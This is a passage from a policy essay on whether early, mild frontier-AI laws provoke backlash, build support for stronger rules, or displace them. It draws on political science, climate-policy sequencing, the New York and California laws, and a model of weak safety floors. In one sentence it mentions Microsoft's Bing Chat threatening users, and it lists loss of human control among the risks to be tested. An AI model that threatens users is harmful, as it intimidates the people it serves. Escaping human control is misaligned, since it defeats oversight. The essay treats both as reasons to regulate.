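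Leicht's preferred order of events has stayed much the same. After several AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies would first have to agree on a standard and a way to check compliance. The government would then have to turn their agreement into law so that no company could defect. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

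### What Jack Clark wrote

Anthropic's Jack Clark raised a related worry in March 2025 in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2025). He asked what to do if powerful AI might arrive by late 2026 or 2027. He had previously supported measures that would be useful whenever it arrived, such as building up independent testing organisations. He said that these would almost certainly be insufficient if it came soon, but that stronger measures could prove to be "regretful actions" if the forecast was wrong.

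One of Clark's examples was a law requiring outsiders to test models before release. Clark, whose company would have to obey such a rule, called it extremely costly and said it "risks creating blowback". He thought the fight over SB 1047 had been a preview of that blowback.

Readers took this in two ways, neither quite what Clark said. Some saw an argument against regulation because it slows progress. Others took him to mean that there is a best time for a safety rule, and that acting too early can leave worse practices in place at the critical moment. His example of strict security inside AI companies comes closest to this second reading, because he thought companies might find the measures onerous and later abandon them. He also used the word "blowback" about compulsory testing, but he did not claim that a failed testing law would leave the world worse off than no law. He did not recommend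 delay, but called the questions "incredibly challenging" and asked for a wider discussion.

The argument about timing holds only if the backlash does more harm than the early rule did good. Suppose a state requires outside testing of AI models in 2025 and repeals the law in 2027 because no danger has appeared. If companies then test less than they would have if the law had never passed, the law has backfired. If they keep the staff and methods they developed under it, the law has done some good despite its repeal.

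### What political scientists have found

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with reforms that did not. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had kept new carriers out. Airlines then rebuilt their routes around the new market, so returning to regulation would have been expensive for them. The 1986 tax reform, which closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, had no such protection. The same congressional committees could reopen the loopholes, and over time they created many new ones. Patashnik concluded that a reform is safer when it breaks up the institutions that served its opponents and gives powerful groups a reason to invest in the new arrangement.

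In his later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or threaten arrangements people are strongly attached to, and that political polarisation makes backlash more common. His evidence includes case studies of immigration, trade, health care and gun control. These are some of the most bitter conflicts in American politics, so they are better evidence of how backlash develops than of how often an ordinary law provokes it.

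Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver's *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015) describes how a policy can weaken its own support. Organised groups may suffer losses they did not foresee when the law passed. Politicians can exploit those losses, because voters tend to care more about a loss than about an equal gain. As people gain experience with a policy, they may also develop workable alternatives, which make the policy easier to replace. The article is mainly theoretical and does not measure how common these processes are.

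Backlash against a new law can come quickly. In 1988 the US Congress expanded Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to cover very large medical bills. Better-off members had to pay a surtax of up to $800 a year from 1989, although most of the new prescription drug cover was not due until 1991. Many of them already had similar insurance from former employers. They protested furiously, and Congress repealed the expansion before the end of 1989. It did not pass a general Medicare drug benefit until 2003.

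The Medicare law fits Leicht's pattern of early costs and late benefits, and the long wait that followed fits his fear about later reform, although much else in American politics changed in between. But millions of voters paid the surtax, whereas the state frontier laws put their direct costs on a handful of companies. Those companies and their investors have plenty of money to organise with, but a duty to publish a safety framework takes little away from them. On Patashnik's account, a law banning downloadable models would be far more likely to cause a backlash, because it would destroy some companies' way of doing business.

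Public support can also fall without anyone organising against a policy. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed that demand for more of a policy depends on the gap between what people want and what they already have:

R = P* − P

Here R is the public's demand for more policy, P* is the level it prefers, and P is the current level. If AI regulation were scored from 0 to 10 for strictness, and the public wanted 6 when the current level was 2, the demand for more would be 4. A new law that raised the level to 4 would cut that demand to 2, even if nobody regretted the law. If a frightening incident then made people want 8, the demand would return to 4.

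Wlezien tested the idea on surveys that had asked Americans since the 1970s whether the government was spending too much or too little. When spending rose, support for further increases tended to fall, most clearly for defence. He and Stuart Soroka later reported similar patterns in Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). They found that the public responds more on prominent issues, and argued that it responds less in federal systems, where voters struggle to tell which government did what.

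Both conditions suggest that frontier AI laws would only weakly reduce public demand for more regulation. Few voters are likely to know what their state requires of AI developers, and the rules come from several governments at once. A drop in demand would also not amount to backlash, since people who are satisfied with a law have no reason to campaign against it. It could still hurt the next bill, which would have fewer supporters and the same opponents.

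### Whether the opposition would have come anyway

Leicht's own essays suggest other causes for the hostility he describes. In February 2025 he wrote that opinion had turned against the Democrats and against technology regulation, and that AI safety policy suffered from its association with both. A cautious campaign that never sought a binding rule might therefore have met hostility too.

Commenters on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay about AI governance, debated the same problem. One argued that the Biden administration's adoption of some safety proposals had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a previously neutral issue. Another doubted that the opposition would last, pointing to Republicans in Congress who were working on AI whistleblower protections. If the first commenter is right, even technocratic measures short of legislation can cause a backlash from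 the party that didn't adopt them.

Some of the opposition came before the rules. In June 2023, months before California's legislators introduced SB 1047, Andreessen was already arguing that AI regulation would lead to a cartel. He later helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the super PAC's founders drew on the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections. They could have copied that strategy even if no one had proposed an AI safety bill.

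SB 1047 may still have led scattered critics to organise. Leicht wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that an unlikely mixture of opponents "assembled and stuck together" during that fight. To test this, a researcher could trace when the opponents first met, hired lobbyists and raised money. If most of that happened in the months after a bill appeared, and the opponents cited the bill in private as well as in public, the case for blaming it would be fairly strong. If spending rose at the same rate in states with no such bill, the growth of the industry would be a better explanation.

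Leicht reports that most of SB 1047's vocal critics kept opposing the bill after legislators removed the clauses they had objected to, which suggests that many of them opposed regulation of this kind in general. If so, they are formidable opponents, but a better-timed bill would also have been less likely to win them over.

Campaigners who wait still want a rule eventually, so the useful comparison is between an early rule and the same rule passed later. If companies and investors organise whenever a serious rule becomes likely, waiting only postpones their opposition. When the later rule is proposed, the industry may have more money to spend, or the public may be more alarmed. A study could compare similar industries that faced similar rules at different stages of growth, though AI changes so quickly that a good match would be hard to find.

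Opposition can also weaken or backfire. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, describes how one model led a firmly pro-innovation administration to move towards an improvised licensing system within about two months. The administration used executive action, which is much easier than getting a law through a divided Congress. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, its first target. Leicht thought the attack gave Bores national publicity and "quite plausibly guaranteed" that the governor would sign his bill.

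## The view that early rules make later ones easier to pass

A law can create supporters as well as opponents. When Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, for example, some firms will start to earn money from auditing frontier AI, which will give them a reason to oppose repealing the requirement and to support extending it. People who hope that early AI rules will lead to stronger ones expect effects like this to outweigh the opposition that a rule provokes.

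### How a law builds its own support

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed what political scientists knew about how policies change later politics. A policy can create a group that wants more of it. American Civil War veterans, for example, organised to demand better pensions after Congress had begun to make them more generous. A policy can also give officials skills that they later use for something more ambitious. When the Depression came, Sweden could build on its experience of running public works. By contrast, when the United States faced an energy crisis in the 1970s, its earlier policies had left it with few officials who knew how to intervene in energy production.

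People also plan around a policy, which makes it harder to abandon. In the American Social Security system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If the government switched to private savings, one generation would have to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own. Pierson partly blames this double payment for President Reagan's failure to restructure public pensions. In Britain, where the public scheme was much less developed, Margaret Thatcher's government managed a large shift towards private provision.

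The frontier AI laws have little of this protection yet. A developer that has hired compliance staff and written a safety framework has spent some money on complying, but it could drop both soon after a repeal. Voters have not made long-term plans that depend on these laws, as they do with retirement benefits. The most likely defenders are the Illinois auditors and the officials in New York's new state office.

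Pierson expected feedback to matter most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage tends to grow. AI policy fits that description, but the early advantage could go to opponents. In the early 1970s, American regulators imposed rules on many industries at once, and executives who previously had little in common formed or revived joint lobbying organisations such as the Business Roundtable. A law that binds only a handful of AI developers is less likely to unite business in this way. Pierson also admitted that nobody knew how common these effects were, since researchers had mostly collected examples.

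### Policy sequencing

Climate researchers have turned the idea of feedback into something closer to a strategy, which they call *policy sequencing*. Many economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is to put a price on carbon, but it is hard to get one through a legislature. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) describes how California and the European Union supported clean technology first, which reduced the cost of cutting emissions and built up industries that wanted further climate policy. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls the result a "green spiral", in which a growing clean-energy industry supports stricter policy, which makes the industry grow further. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) gives a short account.

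Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, explain more precisely how a mild policy could lead to a strict one. They assume that some obstacle stops a government from adopting the strict policy at once. In a successful sequence, the first policy weakens that obstacle, and the government can then go further until it meets the next one. One of the four obstacles they name is free riding, where one place pays to cut emissions while others share the benefit and may attract its businesses. The table gives an example of each obstacle from their study and a possible counterpart in AI, which they did not discuss.

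| Obstacle | How an early climate policy weakened it | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | German subsidies created a protected market in which solar power became cheaper | Compulsory testing creates demand for cheaper and better tests |
| Opposition from those who would lose | Renewable energy companies became a lobby for stricter targets | Auditors and testing firms lobby for wider audits |
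| Lack of expertise or legal powers | California's air quality agency applied decades of experience to climate policy | A state office learns to assess safety frameworks before anyone asks it to judge models |
| Free riding | Other states could adopt California's stricter car standards, and federal standards followed | Similar laws in several states make companies more willing to accept a national one |

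German solar power is the clearest case. In 2000 it needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Costs then fell until renewable power was nearly competitive with fossil fuels, and Germany raised its renewables target from 20% of electricity by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050. In California, clean-energy companies helped defend the state's climate law against a 2010 ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed it.

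These events fit the theory but don't prove it, because the stricter targets might have come anyway. Pahle and colleagues say that to prove it, a researcher would have to identify the obstacle, show exactly how the first policy weakened it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. They concede this is very difficult.

*Starting low, reaching high* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) examines two European policies, using official documents and interviews with 19 experts. One is the emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and makes companies hold a permit for each tonne they emit. The system was very weak when it began in 2005. Each country set its own cap and gave companies nearly all their permits free, and there were so many permits that the price stayed low.

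The weak start turned out to be useful. Low permit prices contradicted companies' predictions of ruinous costs and gave reformers evidence that the system needed tightening. Governments found bargaining with their own industries so unpleasant that they accepted a single European cap in the 2009 reform. Officials who had lacked data on individual companies' emissions learned to collect it. By the 2018 reform, the system had to cut emissions 43% by 2030, and permit prices then rose to between €20 and €30.

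The other policy, the renewable energy directive, suffered more setbacks. Several countries subsidised renewables so generously that costs to electricity customers soared. Spain was the first to cut its support sharply, and similar crises followed in Italy, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. These governments became less willing to accept strict European rules. The 2018 revision raised the Europe-wide target but dropped the binding national ones.

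Leipprand and colleagues attribute much of the difference to design. The trading system kept early costs low and could buy off the companies and countries most likely to resist, mainly with free permits. They also found less evidence than expected that clean-energy companies would campaign for a carbon price. For years, supporters of renewables and supporters of emissions trading treated each other as rivals.

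Their study is the best evidence here that a mild rule can grow stricter partly because of its own effects. But two of the three researchers had helped devise the theory, and they deliberately chose policies where they expected it to work. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often mild first steps fail to lead to stricter rules.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Early climate policy often paid companies to do something new, and those companies then wanted more such policy. The American frontier laws impose duties on developers without paying them. Emissions trading is a closer parallel, because it began as a weak obligation on existing companies and officials learned from it how to monitor them. A legislature that wanted to imitate the solar example could pay for independent safety testing, which would create an industry with an interest in testing requirements.

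### Taking the bill on offer

One argument for accepting an early AI rule doesn't depend on feedback. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) asked why writers who believe AI could cause disasters keep opposing the bills aimed at those disasters. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who is sceptical of most AI regulation, was responding to Kevin Frazier, who had opposed New York's RAISE Act, and to Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had criticised California's SB 1047.

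These critics had complained of vague terms, state officials who lacked the resources to enforce a technical law, and burdens on smaller developers. Salib did not think they were exactly wrong, but said one could make the same complaints about almost any law. Both bills covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, and both let those companies choose their own safeguards. Salib thought the average AI bill was far worse than either.

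Rejecting these bills in the hope of a better federal law was therefore a poor bet. The Trump administration opposed safety regulation, and any law Congress did pass would probably be clumsier. If the states later passed bad or conflicting laws, Congress could still preempt them. In June 2025, when no state had a law against catastrophic AI risk, Salib called preemption "a solution to a problem we do not have".

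Events have mostly supported this argument. None of the current frontier rules came from Congress, and New York and Illinois wrote laws that resemble California's. The evidence from SB 1047 is less clear. Salib predicted that when a law of this kind fails, the likely result is a worse law or none. California passed a milder law a year after the veto, but whether it is worse depends on what a person wanted from SB 1047. The new law dropped the compulsory audits that some people wanted, though critics of SB 1047's vague standards may prefer it.

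Salib compares a bill with its alternatives and says little about how passing it would affect the next bill. A supporter who accepted Leicht's early warnings about backlash would have to weigh that harm against the bill's benefits. But the harm would have to be large to outweigh a reduced chance of mass deaths during the years when nothing else was available.

### Rules that produce evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can be self-defeating, because the companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft dealt with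 the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

Lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side in a lawsuit. A careful company may therefore keep fewer records of danger than a careless one, and a regulator who waits for proof may find none. If the law requires every developer to document risks, keeping no records is no longer the safer choice.

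Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone some rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, which governs how the company does it, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Uncertainty about AI might justify delaying a ban on a type of model, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these would reduce the uncertainty.

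They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had adopted one, a public AI safety institute. The three state laws have since added several more.

Companies may object that publication duties will lead to stricter control. Casper and colleagues reply that if stricter rules do follow, it will be because the published information persuaded legislators that they were needed. This is a reasonable defence of process rules, but it also implies that a company determined to avoid substantive regulation is right to see a disclosure law as a threat. The information could equally favour the companies, since several years of reports without a serious incident would make a licensing law harder to pass,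 and by the same reasoning it should be harder to pass.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study from a group of academics and policy researchers. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it too favoured rules that generate evidence. It recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms. It also argued from historical examples that early choices about a technology and its governance limit later choices.

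The main example is internet security. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him but did not require structural changes. By the time the internet became commercial, so much depended on the original design that it was hard to replace.

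This is good evidence that waiting can be expensive, but weaker evidence that an early law leads to a stricter one, because there was no early law in this case. A rule written in 1980 might also have locked in the wrong design, which is the other danger in Collingridge's dilemma.

In two further cases, companies knew more than they disclosed. Tobacco manufacturers publicly stressed doubt about the harms of smoking while their research confirmed them. Oil companies did the same with global warming, even though ExxonMobil's projections were fairly accurate. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of similar motives, but they conclude that governments need independent checks on what companies report. They also conclude that earlier disclosure would have spared the tobacco industry some of the lawsuits that cost it more than $200 billion.

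They also describe three successes more briefly. American pesticide regulators re-examine products as knowledge improves, and building codes keep absorbing new engineering without stopping construction. Seat belts took longer to gain acceptance. The federal government required them in new cars from 1968 despite opposition from carmakers, and in a 1984 poll 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, though such laws are now uncontroversial. So a safety rule can outlast a long period of public resistance, but AI may change too fast to wait sixteen years for opinion to shift.

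### Anthropic's sequence

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's record as a sequence of this kind. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. In his view, a detailed law at that time would probably have required a lot of useless work and missed the most important risks.

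Amodei said this had already happened with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements, minor ones could take 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would help legislators see what a more precise law should cover.

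By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for the next step. Anthropic published a legislative proposal, modelled on aviation regulation, that would require a qualified outside body to test every model above a computing threshold. This could be a public agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research done by AI, which could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if the results showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers, and the proposal calls for safeguards against political favouritism in the use of this power.

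Amodei expects that a third stage may be needed, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He does not want to legislate for it yet, for the same reason he did not want mandatory testing in 2024.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It is a leading developer and has long tested its models for these dangers, so mandatory tests might disrupt its work less than a newcomer's. Developers of downloadable models could find a power to reverse releases especially burdensome. Anthropic would also have to submit its own models, and could lose a great deal if the government blocked one. It might still prefer a test with written criteria to improvised decisions like the administration's ban on Mythos that same month.

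The sequence may also have been less deliberate than this account implies. Amodei says that transparency was the right approach at the time, but also that such modest measures "felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers favoured leaving AI alone. If a company asks for as much as it can get, and asks for more when the politics change, it will look in retrospect as if it had planned the sequence.

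Amodei credits Mythos, rather than the transparency laws, with making the second step possible, because in his view it made the risks undeniable. By the standard that Pahle and colleagues set for climate policy, this is not yet a case of one rule making another easier to pass. The first laws may still have helped in less visible ways, for instance by getting developers used to outside scrutiny, but so far the technology seems to have created the political opening.

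### What waiting does to the companies

Supporters of early rules can also argue that delay could entrench incumbents, because the leading companies grow richer while legislators wait and can put some of that money into politics. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue that spends 0.1% of it on lobbying and campaigns spends $1 million a year. If its revenue reaches $50 billion before a serious bill appears, the same share is $50 million.

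Companies can also influence what legislators believe. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also describe how industries used scientific doubt to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Amodei worries that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state, as some companies did in America's Gilded Age, and wants checks on companies as well as governments.

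This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The history shows that rich industries can postpone regulation for decades, but not that each year of delay made them harder to regulate. Most of them did face strict rules in the end. In AI, supporters of regulation have also gained strength over time. Amodei describes a "remarkable public backlash" against leaving AI unregulated, and says it has made policymakers unusually open to action.

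The commercial half of the argument is even weaker for existing laws. Waiting may well leave fewer companies at the frontier, but an early requirement to publish a safety framework would not have prevented that, because it does not make chips cheaper or bring start-ups more customers. Acting early could do more to limit the companies' political power, by giving officials independent information before they come to depend entirely on the industry for it.

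### When the first step is also the last

The forces that protect a law from repeal can also make it harder to improve. People become attached to the existing policy, and a stricter one may threaten them. In their work on climate policy, Meckling and colleagues warn that a sequence of policies can work politically and still let companies collect excessive profits, or lock a country into an inefficient policy. Subsidies are a common example, because the industries that receive them resist losing them even after the subsidies have achieved their purpose.

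Companies can use a weak first rule to prevent stronger ones, as tobacco manufacturers did. The first federal rule, in 1966, required cigarette packets to carry one line saying that smoking might be hazardous. Manufacturers had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weaker federal rules then preempted the states' efforts to go further. Some critics of today's AI laws fear a similar outcome, and argue that a mild law can displace a strong one even without preemption.

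Legislators can reduce the risk by how they write the first law. Pahle and colleagues suggest expiry dates for temporary measures and stress monitoring, so that governments notice when a policy has stopped working. The European trading system included reviews from the start, which gave reformers regular chances to tighten it. New York's law has a modest version of this, a yearly report on possible amendments that the legislature is free to ignore.

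The law also needs supporters who would gain from a stricter one. A developer that has built a compliance department may defend the existing law against repeal and still fight a regulator with the power to block its models. Independent auditors would benefit from a stricter law. But Frazier objected to the RAISE Act partly because there might not be enough auditors to check compliance with it, so it could be some years before they have much influence in a legislature.

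## The view that a weak first law displaces a stronger one

A mild law can block a stronger one even when nearly everyone is content with it, whereas backlash requires opponents angry enough to organise. For example, the legislature passes a mild law, companies accept it, and when someone proposes a stricter bill a year later, most legislators think they have already dealt with AI.

Critics of industry influence have argued that a weak first law can displace a stronger one. In *Against AI Half Measures* (2025), Hartzog, Richards and colleagues consider four popular approaches inadequate by themselves: transparency, bias reduction, company ethics codes, and more control for individuals. They call these approaches vital, but fear that the measures give the impression "that our rules are sufficient and that lawmakers have done enough", an impression that suits the industry. In privacy law, they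 say, companies turned procedural duties into box-checking and kept business models built on surveillance. They prefer duties of loyalty and care towards users, and outright bans on the most dangerous systems.

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, made a similar argument about audits. It wrote that a set of tools including audits and impact assessments, promoted with the industry's encouragement, "is displacing structural approaches" that would require deeper changes. Companies can treat such procedures as a routine business expense. The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, who expected licensing to be a "superficial checkbox exercise" that left companies free of any real liability.

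Some AI safety advocates share the worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls California's law a good first step, but objects to making it the national rule. The law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group therefore wants outside audits.

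So critics disagree about which laws are strong enough, and a law that one prefers may seem a half measure to another. The AI Now Institute was mainly concerned with audits for harms such as bias, where standards are vague and companies pay the auditors, but its objection could also apply to the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Anyone who says a weak law displaced a stronger one therefore needs to specify which stronger law they mean.

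### Whether a mild measure satisfies people

The closest experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can reduce demand for strict rules by voluntarily taking modest steps. They asked voters, activists and government officials how strongly they supported measures such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary schemes and asked again. In these schemes, either half or all of the industry promised to use 30% or 70% recycled content.

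Even modest schemes reduced all three groups' support for strict rules, especially when every company joined. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which most of the effect came from industry-wide participation. Supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted a weak measure, and 4% when it adopted a demanding one.

A disclosure law for frontier developers is similarly broad and shallow, because it requires every large developer to publish a safety framework but lets each decide what to put in it. If people react to such a law as they did to the recycling promises, it could greatly reduce demand for a stricter one. But a law may lead people to see the problem as serious, which a company's promise may not do, and people may be harder to satisfy when the risk is mass deaths rather than packaging waste.

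*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) found that company action can instead increase public support for legislation. Announcements that companies were changing practices, such as by selling cage-free eggs, could have this effect in two studies, though it depended on people's politics. The two findings may be compatible, because the laws in these studies required what companies had already begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about stricter rules. A voluntary practice might make people more willing to require it by law but less interested in stricter rules.

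California's law largely made existing practice mandatory, and Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that Anthropic described the bill that way when endorsing it. The law still has some value because companies had been publishing their safety policies inconsistently, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes.

However, Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can abandon a commitment just by publishing a new framework. The framework could even state that the company does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law also does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market. Leading companies give up little by supporting a law like this, and they can cite it when someone proposes stricter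 rules.

### What happened in New York

New York is the best example so far of a mild law becoming a ceiling. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act stricter than California's law. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's, almost word for word. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes an unnamed source saying California's law "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling".

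The legislature's version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final law has no such prohibition. The maximum penalties, originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, fell by 90%. The legislature's version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model. The final law has a revenue test, which largely spares companies with a powerful model but few customers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York weakened its incident reporting by copying just 12 lines from California's law, which the newspaper describes as documenting disasters instead of warning of them.

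Legislative leaders won some changes that strengthened the governor's proposal before she signed the act, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Even so, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls the outcome a rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other places adopt California's rules.

It is less clear that California's law kept New York from enacting a stronger one. The technology industry had spent heavily against the RAISE Act, and the super PAC Leading the Future launched an advertisement attacking the bill's sponsor the same week Lapowsky reported Governor Hochul's proposal. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said campaign donations do not affect government decisions. Without California's text to copy, Hochul might have signed a stronger bill, but she might have vetoed it, as Newsom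 had vetoed SB 1047.

One detail supports the displacement view. Lapowsky's sources said that the proposal went further than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, and that the lobby preferred some of the original wording. Industry pressure alone does not explain this well. It makes more sense if Hochul wanted to match California, whose law gave her a respectable model.

### A model of a weak rule that backfires

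A weak rule can also reduce safety directly because of how companies respond to it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model of two firms that share revenue. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and decides how much to invest in its safety. A specialist firm, such as one that sells software to hospitals, then adapts the AI model and can make it safer. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's final product, or both.

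The numbers below are a simplified illustration of the model and do not describe any real market. Revenue equals the safety of the final product, and the firms split it equally. Each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *g* and the specialist adds *s*, then:

Developer's profit = (g + s)/2 − g²

Specialist's profit = (g + s)/2 − s²

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
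|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.45 on the specialist alone | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Floor of 0.30 on the developer alone | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Floors of 0.30 on the developer and 0.60 on the final product | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With no rule, each firm adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the final product reaches 0.50. A floor of 0.45 on the final product is below that level, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 whatever happens. If the developer adds nothing, it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.025 in revenue. The specialist then has to do all the work, and accepts because a profit of 0.0225 is better than none. It adds no more than the floor requires, because further safety would cost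 it more than the revenue it would gain. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.45 and moves most of the profit to the developer.

With these numbers, a floor on the specialist below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its own work. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety. A floor of 0.60 on the specialist alone would raise safety to 0.60, but the developer would contribute only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist in business, and would take all the profit.

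When each firm has its own floor, both earn more than they did without regulation. They could not reliably achieve this by agreement. If the developer added 0.30 in reliance on the specialist's promise, the specialist would earn slightly more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its word, and the developer would earn 0.185, less than it earns with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the extra investment. A law that binds both firms removes the problem. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation, which would be a more innocent motive than raising their rivals' costs.

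Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak floor on the specialist alone reduces safety whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue, even if the split is unequal. The same thing happens in a fuller version of the model, in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. A floor on the developer alone never has this effect. A safety rule should therefore bind the company that builds the general-purpose model, and not only the firms that adapt it.

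The American frontier laws do bind that company, so the model does not imply that they make AI less safe. The risk it describes is more relevant to laws that regulate only the uses of AI. The frontier laws also set no minimum level of safety, which makes them hard to fit into the model.

The model has a single developer, whereas a real specialist could switch to a more careful competitor, and it assumes that the regulator enforces every floor perfectly. The illustration reduces safety to a single number that customers pay for. But the victims of a catastrophe might never have bought the product, so companies may earn very little by preventing one. If they would invest nothing in preventing it without a rule, a weak floor cannot reduce their effort. The model also leaves out politics, including the possibility that lawmakers pass a weak floor and then lose interest in a higher one, so it is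 not evidence about whether a weak first law displaces a stronger one.

### Whether legislators will strengthen a weak law

Supporters of mild laws can reply that a legislature is free to amend them, and California has already added to its own. In September 2026, a year after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reports that on the same day he signed a second bill, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

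In 2025 the AI Now Institute criticised an early version of SB 813 for letting companies certify their own models and use the certificate as a defence in court. The signed law relies on outside assessors, but rules on how outsiders can assess a model are a smaller step than Illinois's compulsory audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* had predicted that advocates would keep pressing for compulsory audits in California and New York, whose first laws left them out.

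How easily a law can be improved depends partly on which legislature passed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change. A weak federal law would therefore be more likely to remain unchanged, and it would do more damage if it also preempted state laws. The group wants any federal law to let an agency change which companies it covers and what they must report. That would make the law easier to correct, but it would also give officials the kind of discretion that Ball expects interest groups to exploit.

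A law that is easy to amend is also easy to weaken, and New York weakened its act before it took effect. So it matters whether later changes strengthen or weaken the rules, and why. If California's law is a ceiling, we would expect legislators elsewhere to continue to drop stronger clauses and cite consistency with California as the reason. We would also expect states that already have a mild law to adopt strict rules more slowly than similar states that have none. If the law is a floor, we would expect later laws to keep its duties and add to them, ideally because officials learned from the frameworks and incident reports it required companies to produce.

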